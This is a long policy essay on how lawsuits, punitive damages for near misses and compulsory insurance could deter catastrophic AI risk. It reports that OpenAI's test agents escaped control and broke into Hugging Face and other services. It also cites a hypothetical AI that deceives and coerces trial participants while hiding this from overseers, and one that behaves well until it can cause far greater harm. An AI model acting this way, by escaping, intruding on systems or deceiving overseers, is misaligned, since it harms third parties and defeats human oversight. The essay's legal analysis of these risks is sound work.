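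The state wants OpenAI to change the practices at issue, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties. The penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. California law allows up to $2,500 for each one, so if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it instead counted misleading statements to a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court accepted a count of misleading statements when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The profits are harder to work out, because agents in a test environment do not earn any. The state would have to show what OpenAI gained by testing cheaply or quickly.

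OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told Boone that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the California Attorney General, who disputes this and says the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The case has just begun, and no judge has tested either account.

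The two November suits can test whether general laws give judges enough power to control a dangerous activity in advance. California's suit tests this only in part, because it depended on an actual break-in and would have come too late if the agents' first escape had been catastrophic. A victory in either suit would show little about whether expected damages make developers careful, because neither is an ordinary tort claim for damages. The nonprofits cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and California is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

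### Should judges decide how safe AI has to be?

The main objection to such suits is that judges know too little about AI and have no mandate to regulate it. The Supreme Court raised similar concerns about climate change in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when it rejected a federal common law nuisance suit against power companies. Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency authority to regulate carbon emissions from power plants, and the court thought an expert agency was better equipped to do this than individual judges ruling case by case. The argument about mandate is weaker for AI, because Congress has not given any agency the job of limiting frontier models. But Congress's failure to act is arguably also a decision, which voters can change.

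The broadest orders would be hard for judges to enforce without technical expertise. To enforce the freeze the nonprofits want, a judge would have to decide whether a new model is more capable than an old one. The new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, or no better at anything but a tenth of the price. Compliance would be even harder to judge under the order sought by eight states that sued OpenAI in October over injuries to chatbot users. According to Claims Journal, they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for that, and an injunction has to be clear enough for the defendant to know what would violate it.

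Courts have been wary of broad orders in copyright cases. In 2025 a federal judge refused music publishers a temporary injunction against Anthropic because it was overbroad and not needed to prevent irreparable harm (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, claimants will probably have more success seeking narrower commitments and guardrails than an order to stop training. Judges may take a threat to life more seriously than lost royalties, but they would face the same problem of writing an enforceable order.

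Judges can get help with the science. In the Reserve Mining case, Judge Lord appointed Arnold Brown, a pathologist from the Mayo Clinic, as an impartial expert. Brown could not predict whether the water would give people cancer, but he advised against leaving a known human carcinogen in it. In a 2009 article about the collider, the law professor Eric Johnson argued that a judge who cannot follow the physics can still ask whether the people vouching for it have jobs that depend on the answer, and whether they have missed errors before. Both questions are worth asking of AI developers that test their own models.

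A court needs much less expertise to enforce a company's own promises. If OpenAI tells the public that it monitors its agents constantly, a judge can check whether anyone was monitoring them in July without deciding how much monitoring would be ideal. OpenAI has also made at least one promise directly to California. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), it signed a binding agreement with the attorney general in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

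Enforcing promises cannot produce more safety than companies have promised, however, and it favors those that promise little. A developer that pledges ten safeguards and keeps eight is probably safer than one that pledges three and keeps them all, but only the first has deceived anyone. Vague commitments are also hard to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes it sets no mandatory timeline or penalty. A law requiring specific commitments would solve much of this problem, but legislators would have to pass it.

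Courts can also order disclosure without deciding how safe AI should be. During a lawsuit, a judge can make a developer hand over its incident reports, test results and internal warnings, and can penalise it for refusing. Disclosure matters most when outsiders know very little, and the public does not know what happened in most of the 80 or more cases in which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents. If California's suit made those records public, regulators, insurers and rival developers could use them, whatever the court decided about nuisance.

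To stop OpenAI from responding by keeping fewer records, a judge could order it to record and report every future escape, so that omitting one would be contempt. The order would be easy to write and fairly easy to check. But it would bind only OpenAI, so it would not reveal escapes at other developers. The company's complaint about being singled out has some force here, because although the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, only OpenAI so far faces a state suit over escaped agents.

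The first ruling may come in Florida's suit against OpenAI. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)), and the state's request to stop new models without outside oversight was still pending in mid-November. Florida also seeks a narrower order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A judge reluctant to supervise the training of AI models could grant only the narrower order.

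## Could courts punish near misses to deter catastrophes?

An injunction binds only the companies it names. Courts could make other developers more careful by raising what any company expects to pay when it causes harm. Punitive damages can do this because a defendant pays them on top of compensation, as a punishment and a deterrent.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total should then be the loss divided by the chance of paying:

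D = L / q.

In the earlier example, the storage company paid for only three out of four accidents, so it did not buy the $50,000 precaution. If the court divides the $10 million loss by three quarters, each successful claim costs the company $13.3 million. The precaution then saves the company the full $60,000, so the company buys it.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company that always pays for its accidents usually needs no further deterrent, even if it behaved disgracefully. Courts, however, consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is when they set punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that these damages punish the right people, because a corporation's shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

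The rule stops working when the loss exceeds the company's assets, because multiplying damages cannot make a company pay money it does not have.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an accident does limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, which he calls a near miss or warning shot, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

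*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the hundred participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would follow instructions, and they could not have been sure beforehand that its failure would be so limited.

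The right award for a near miss depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer can pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected damages are only $5 million, $95 million less than the harm. If near misses have a 1 in 100 chance each year, the developer must pay an extra $9.5 billion for each one to make up the difference. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the extra payment rises to $475 billion, which the developer cannot afford.

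| Yearly chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Extra damages needed for each | Share of expected harm the developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $9.5 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 500 | 20 | $47.5 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $95 billion | 55% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | $475 billion | 15% |

In the last two rows, the developer pays everything it has for a near miss, and that is still too little. If y is the most the developer can pay, the method makes it pay for the whole risk only if there are at least L/y − 1 near misses for each catastrophe, which here is 19. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes a similar point. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

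Damages for near misses would fall far short of covering the risk of human extinction. If extinction is valued at the earlier figure of $80,000 trillion, a developer with $50 billion would bear the whole risk only if there were about 1.6 million near misses for every extinction. The prospect of losing $50 billion could still make the developer more careful than it is now.

### Dividing the bill

Weil gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

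S = N · (Cₚ / Cₜ) · (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, Cₚ is the claimant's own loss, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm expected from what the developer did.

Suppose a near miss in the hypothetical would do $10 million of harm. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected compensable harm, Cₜ, is $100,000 a year, and the formula gives the correct total of $9.5 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating Cₜ from the harm the system has actually done. That would make Cₜ $10 million and the total award $95 million, a hundredth of the amount needed for deterrence. His clinical trial example has the same problem, since $2 billion is the right total only if the developer was certain to have a near miss.

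The last fraction increases the award when preventing the claimant's injury would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Eₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of these values across all compensable harm. A patient whom the system deceived might therefore receive five times as much as a patient equally injured by a simple dosing error.

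### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He reasoned that such a disaster requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. The developer would be strictly liable and would owe

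D = (M + H) · Fᵏ,

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, and k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. They include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, and fighting the owner for control. If M is $1 million and F is 10, an accident that does $1 million of harm costs $200 million when two conditions contributed and $2 billion when three did.

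In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula gives every condition equal weight and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. In the example, a dispute over whether the system was really improving itself could change the award by $1.8 billion. Hanson's formula means the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but the award may have little to do with the actual risk.

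Hanson would pay most of the extra money to a much wider group than the victims, and Weil suggests putting part of it into an AI safety fund.

### Can a jury put a number on the risk?

Under Weil's proposal, a jury has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts may disagree enormously. One might put the hypothetical system's yearly chance of causing the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 10 million. If the yearly chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the first estimate leads to an award of $95 billion and the second to $9.5 million.

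Jurors struggle to calculate punitive damages even when given a formula. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi had 353 people eligible for jury service apply such formulas to a series of cases, and few reached the correct figure. Hearing what the claimant's lawyer wanted, or what the press had reported about similar awards, led people to abandon the formula.

Not everyone trusts this research. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes the case against juries that Viscusi and Reid Hastie made in a related article. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury studies by Viscusi and others because Exxon, which was then challenging a punitive award, had partly funded them.

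Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right on average, because a developer's care depends on the amount it expects to pay. He adds that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before anyone has seen how the system fails. Experts could use tests of the system to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If both are 1%, that route adds a risk of 1 in 10,000.

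His comparison with regulators is fair, but awards that are right on average can still deter too little if some exceed the developer's assets. If one jury in ten awarded $95 billion and the other nine awarded nothing, the average would be the correct $9.5 billion, but a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 billion. Jurors also have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment suggests that people find this difficult.

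### Preventing the small incidents only

A developer that owes billions for every near miss might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train its agents to avoid the computers of companies likely to sue.

Whether this would pay depends on how courts set the award. The table shows how much three precautions would save the developer in expected punitive damages if the chance of a near miss starts at 1 in 100.

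| What the precaution halves | Yearly saving if each near miss costs a fixed $9.5 billion | Yearly saving if juries use Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss and of a catastrophe | $47.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Chance of a near miss only | $47.5 million | Nothing |
| Chance of a catastrophe only | Nothing | $47.5 million |

A fixed award gives the developer no reason to prefer precautions that also prevent catastrophes over those that prevent only near misses. Weil's formula gives it a reason, because the award for each near miss doubles to $19 billion if near misses become half as common while the catastrophic risk stays the same.

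The developer can still avoid the award by eliminating near misses altogether, as Weil concedes. It also gains by making them so rare that it could not pay the correct award. If it cuts the annual chance of a near miss from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, the correct award rises from $47.5 billion to $95 billion. The developer can pay only $50 billion, so it saves an expected $45 million a year while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

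Hiding incidents may be cheaper than preventing them. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more losses of control, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If half of all near misses stayed hidden, Polinsky and Shavell's rule would double the award for the rest. But doubling the award would also double what a developer saves by hiding a near miss, the same problem that arose with DuPont.

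Many near misses would never reach a court even if the developer disclosed them. If an agent escapes from a test and a technician shuts it down before it does any damage, nobody has an injury to sue over, however dangerous the escape was.

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil accepts that his method does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to follow smaller incidents. For example, an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could do something far more harmful. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that this could leave the most capable systems under-deterred, because they would either be fine or do something terrible and get away with it.

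Weil answered that some attempts would probably fail, and that other systems would reveal themselves early because their goals were narrow or short-term. He also pointed out that the method can work without any near misses, as long as developers think them likely. Still, he called this a real uncertainty, and he would consider requiring government approval for new models if near misses proved unlikely.

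The ratio of near misses to catastrophes may well fall as systems improve. A very capable system might be caught only rarely, unlike a clumsy one, and could do far more damage. Punishing near misses would then work least well for the most dangerous systems. The incidents of 2026 suggest that near misses are common now, but they are poor evidence about much more capable systems.

### What American law allows

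The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama man bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court halved. The Supreme Court held that even $2 million was grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

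In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1. In the hypothetical, deterrence would require a ratio of 950 to 1 for a near miss that did $10 million of harm. At nine to one, a court could add only $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of the amount needed.

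The Supreme Court has allowed punitive damages to take some account of harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. The main opinion used a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, where a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

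*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more serious obstacle. The court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that it may count only potential harm to the claimant. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might kill would be outside the case. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the claimant is an expected harm of $1,000.

Weil hopes that a statute would help by giving developers fair notice of what they might owe. Lack of notice was one of the court's concerns in *Gore*, but a statute might not overcome the rule about people outside the case. Calandrillo (2012) calls the court's approach misguided, and the court's ratios have little to do with deterrence. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, punitive damages would be 99 times the harm if a company pays for only one accident in a hundred.

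State law also restricts punitive damages. Most states require malice, recklessness or something else worse than ordinary negligence, and many cap the amount. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that caps make punitive awards smaller but do not affect whether courts make them. Weil argues that deterrence does not justify the malice requirement, since compensatory damages alone can deter too little whatever the defendant's state of mind. State courts could drop the requirement, but he does not expect them to. They have not adopted even Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which is a smaller change, and legislatures that reform tort law almost always make suing harder.

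Weil also favours strict liability. But in Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

### Applying the test to Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the near misses that Weil describes. The harm that damages could compensate was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Xinhua says the agents got into five customer datasets. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) points out the larger risk that escaped agents could break into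 a bank or a hospital.

Before a court could award punitive damages on Weil's principle, it would have to hold OpenAI liable for the break-in and, under present law, find that the company had been at least reckless. Evidence that OpenAI ignored earlier escapes would help prove both. The court would then have to decide which catastrophe the break-in was a near miss for, how likely that catastrophe should have seemed when the tests began, and whether the precautions that would have prevented the break-in would also have reduced the risk of that catastrophe.

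Better isolation during testing would probably keep agents from escaping and attacking hospitals, as well as Hugging Face. It would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a model after its release, so the court should leave that risk out of the award.

The probability would be much harder to agree on. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported data loss fairly benign but wants the law to treat the technology as exceptionally dangerous. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks the real lesson is that self-serving hype misleads regulators. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* distinguishes a machine escaping on its own from an engineer setting up the test environment badly. A badly built environment would make the incident less alarming, but it would not explain why the agents attacked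 another company once they had internet access.

The punitive award might not have to be enormous. Suppose the court put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from OpenAI's testing at 1 in 100,000, and OpenAI could pay $50 billion. The expected harm beyond what OpenAI could pay would be $9.5 million a year. OpenAI found that its agents had breached four other services in the same episode, according to Forlini. If the company should have expected about five such victims a year, each could receive $1.9 million in punitive damages. If Hugging Face had lost $1 million, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be about two to one, well within the Supreme Court's usual limit. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, each award would be $190 million and the ratio would be 190 to one. The limit on ratios therefore matters least when near misses are common and the catastrophic risk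 is small.

Hugging Face has not given a court the chance to punish a near miss. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity research instead of suing, according to TechSpot. California's suit does not require a judge to estimate the monetary value of a catastrophe that did not happen.

No court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's proposal by late 2026. He told AXRP that he was discussing parts of it with state legislators, many of whom feared opposing the technology industry. Harvard (2026) advertised a February talk where he would outline the framework again. Weil thinks its chances would improve if politicians began seriously considering a ban or pause on advanced AI, because making developers pay for the risks they take would then look like the less extreme option.

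## Can compulsory insurance make up for what liability lacks?

Raising damages does not further deter a company that could not have paid the lower ones. A government can address this by requiring risky businesses to buy liability insurance before they operate, as almost every American state requires of drivers. The insurer then owes the damages the company can't pay, and it charges the company for the risk in advance.

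Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, worked out when compulsory insurance makes people more careful. Suppose the law requires every storage site to carry a $10 million policy, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. An insurer that can check for the first precaution, which costs $50,000 a year, charges $40,000 a year with it and $100,000 without it. The company with $2 million spends $90,000 a year in total if it takes the precaution and $100,000 if it doesn't, so it takes the precaution. Without the law, it expected to pay only $20,000 a year in damages, so it didn't.

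The premium also affects whether a site opens. The second storage site would earn $70,000 a year, and a company with $2 million found it profitable before insurance was compulsory. With the premium, the company would have to spend $90,000 to run the site, so it rightly stays closed.

An insurer that cannot tell careful sites from careless ones has to charge them all the same. Buying the precaution doesn't lower a company's premium, so no company buys it and each pays $100,000. The company with $2 million is as careless as before. A company with $9 million becomes less careful, because it used to buy the precaution to protect its own money and now the insurer pays. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found signs of this moral hazard among American drivers. Traffic deaths rose as compulsory insurance laws led more drivers to buy insurance.

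Insurers usually limit moral hazard with a deductible, which makes the customer pay the first part of any loss. The deductible would have to be at least $8.3 million to make the precaution worth buying, far more than the poorer company has. Deductibles are therefore least effective for the companies that a mandate is meant to reach.

If the insurer can see the precaution, the policy need not cover the whole loss. The company with $2 million would need only about $6.3 million of cover to reach the $8.3 million it must have at stake. Shavell gives another reason for setting the requirement below the full harm, which is that some people cannot pay the premium in advance, even though what they want to do is worth more than the harm it risks.

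### Requiring assets instead

A government could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets. If the minimum were $9 million, every company that met it would buy the precaution, and no insurer would have to inspect anything. But the company with $2 million would have to close. Closing would be good if its site earns $70,000 a year and bad if it earns $300,000, because the site costs society $100,000 a year without the precaution.

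| Rule | Company with $2 million | Company with $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Operates without the precaution | Buys the precaution |
| Must own $9 million | Has to close | Buys the precaution |
| Must carry a $10 million policy, cheaper with the precaution | Buys the precaution | Buys the precaution |
| Must carry a $10 million policy, same price for all | Operates without the precaution | Operates without the precaution |

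Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and may be worse when they cannot. He also shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a company that can pay for nearly all the harm is almost as careful as one that can pay for all of it, so barring it from the activity achieves little.

Requiring the money up front would be much more expensive. If each site had to deposit $10 million in cash that earned nothing, and capital costs the company 10% a year, the deposit would cost it $1 million a year to guard against $40,000 of expected harm.

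### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement to prevent leaks. Small Texas operators could avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving the state to plug the well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank to pay if the operator does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the operator's finances and safety record, so this was close to the case in which the insurer can observe the operator's precautions.

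Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence, in a month assigned by the state. This let Boomhower compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

Many small operators left the industry. The rule raised the share of operators leaving that year from about 10% to about 16%, according to estimates in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Of the smallest fifth, which took in less than about $27,000 a year, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Production from the smallest four fifths fell by about 5%, and most of it moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

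Companies that left the industry after the rule abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. These improvements came partly from operators taking more care and partly from operators with the worst records leaving.

Blowouts fell by 69% in Texas, but that figure is less reliable. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual companies, and his comparison starts when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Compared with Louisiana, the fall was 51%, with a wide margin of error. He found that the other rules Texas changed at the time were mainly procedural, so the bond is still the most likely cause of the overall improvement.

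Supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rule complained that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization (2003). Prices may have been high because insurers had correctly spotted bad risks, or because too few insurers were selling bonds after the attacks of September 2001. In the second case, the rule would have closed some wells worth running.

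The improvement has not solved the problem of abandoned wells. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 wells with no solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*, 2026). Small bonds are probably one reason. An operator with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, or about $500 a well, far less than it usually costs to plug one. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells with little revenue left are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after changing hands. A bond that covers a small fraction of the harm leaves most of the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

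### Fuel tanks

Underground tanks at petrol stations rust and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring their owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that the requirement reaches small companies that would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy. It is also easy to enforce, because officials can check an insurance certificate much faster than they can check a station's tank maintenance.

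Many owners never dealt with an insurer, because their states set up funds to provide the cover. These funds typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new or about to fail, and got most of their money from a petrol tax. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

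*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

One large private insurer charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved its owner over $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, after discounting. At least one insurer refused to cover the oldest bare steel tanks.

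The study compares two kinds of compulsory cover, so it does not show how much better either is than no cover. It is good evidence on what matters most in Shavell's model, which is whether the premium depends on the precautions taken. Privately insured owners might have hidden more leaks, since a claim raises their premium. But Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and buyers normally test the soil before taking over a station.

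Insurers had plenty of evidence for judging the risk, because the three states had records of about 236,000 tanks, leaks were common, and the average leak cost $125,000 to clean up. Insurers have none of these advantages with nuclear accidents.

### Nuclear power

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at a price the owners could afford. The Act requires owners to carry insurance and caps their liability to the public after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the layers of insurance as they stood in July 2025.

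| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the first layer. That layer's $500 million limit applies to each site over the life of the policy. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025.

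The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and they all owe the same amount per reactor, whoever caused it. A careful owner therefore gains little in this layer from its own precautions. But each owner can lose $158 million per reactor through someone else's carelessness, so the owners have a reason to watch each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants.

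The scheme has compensated people quickly. After Three Mile Island, adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available.

That accident was small compared with the one at Fukushima. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at about $190 billion, of which roughly $120 billion was for compensation and clean-up outside the plant. The $120 billion alone is more than seven times what the American layers could pay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners do not pay the full cost of the accidents they might cause. Congress has nevertheless extended the scheme to 2065.

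Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $116 billion. The owner would not pay the $100 billion above the cap, so the subsidy is worth roughly $1 million a year in expected costs, about as much as the premium.

Nobody can say how much the insurance has improved safety, because there are no American reactors outside the scheme for comparison and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects those in it. Price-Anderson shows that a compulsory scheme can raise $16 billion for a risk that insurers once refused, but Congress had to cap liability first.

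### What happened with cyber insurance

An insurer can look up a tank's age and material, but it has no comparable list of things to check for an AI model. The closest precedent, insurance against hacking and data breaches, is discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to make their customers more secure, and that AI insurers would find it even harder.

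Cyber insurers started with little data, because for many years the law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and afterwards they doubled or tripled many premiums.

They also struggled to judge a company's security. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and feared that closer inspection would send customers to a rival. They usually set the premium by the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before, just as a storage company does when its insurer cannot see the precaution.

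Cyber insurers' own claims files often omitted which safeguards had been in place during an attack. Lawyers whom the insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept this information out of the record so that nobody could use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help their customers limit liability in similar ways without making the systems safer. They would prefer laws that require developers to report risks and incidents, such as California's.

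Schwarcz and the law professor Kenneth Abraham had earlier made a wider case against insurers as regulators in a 2022 article. Trout cites it for examples of insurers underpricing risks to win market share, failing to work together, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

There are better precedents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out that insurers paid for laboratories to test electrical goods and in 1959 founded an institute that still crash-tests cars. All three work with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance and which Dattani and Kvist helped to found. They credit the institute with helping to cut American road deaths per mile by 90% over the twentieth century, but better roads, seat belt laws and emergency medicine helped too. In both cases insurers also had thousands of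 fires and crashes to learn from.

### A narrow mandate for frontier developers

Trout's proposal is designed to avoid much of what went wrong with cyber insurance. He would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but not against routine failures. He argues that customers already punish a developer whose product keeps failing, but nobody does the same for a rare disaster that harms people who aren't customers. Trout's employer, AIUC, could benefit from the larger market his proposal would create.

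He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Without rivals, the insurer could inspect its customers strictly without losing them to a more lenient competitor. With only about five customers, it could also send engineers instead of a questionnaire. These are advantages over cyber insurance, but they do not supply the missing data on how often catastrophes happen.

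A mutual could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. An insurer that covered all five developers in the earlier example would keep the whole $300 million saving from the $200 million project, so it would fund the project.

The same sharing of losses weakens each member's own motive to be careful. Suppose a $30 million precaution would reduce one developer's yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss by 1 in 500, which would cut expected losses by $40 million. If the five members split every loss equally, that developer would save only $8 million, less than the precaution costs, and would not take it. The other four would save a total of $32 million, so they would want the mutual to insist on the precaution. A mutual therefore needs the power to set conditions and inspect its members, and the members have to be willing to use that power against one another. If all five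 would rather move fast, they might agree on weak conditions.

Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its own parent. If only the parent's money backs the policy, victims can collect no more than they could without it, and no outsider checks the developer's precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

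For the richest developers, the case for a mandate rests almost entirely on the insurer acting as a regulator. A developer that could pay $200 billion would already bear the full cost of a $20 billion loss. Insuring that loss would put less of its own money at risk, so a mandate would improve safety only if the insurer demanded more precautions than the developer would have taken anyway. Trout thinks it would, because founders tend to be overconfident and are rushed by competition. A mandate would help more directly with a start-up that has $5 billion, since it couldn't cover such a loss itself.

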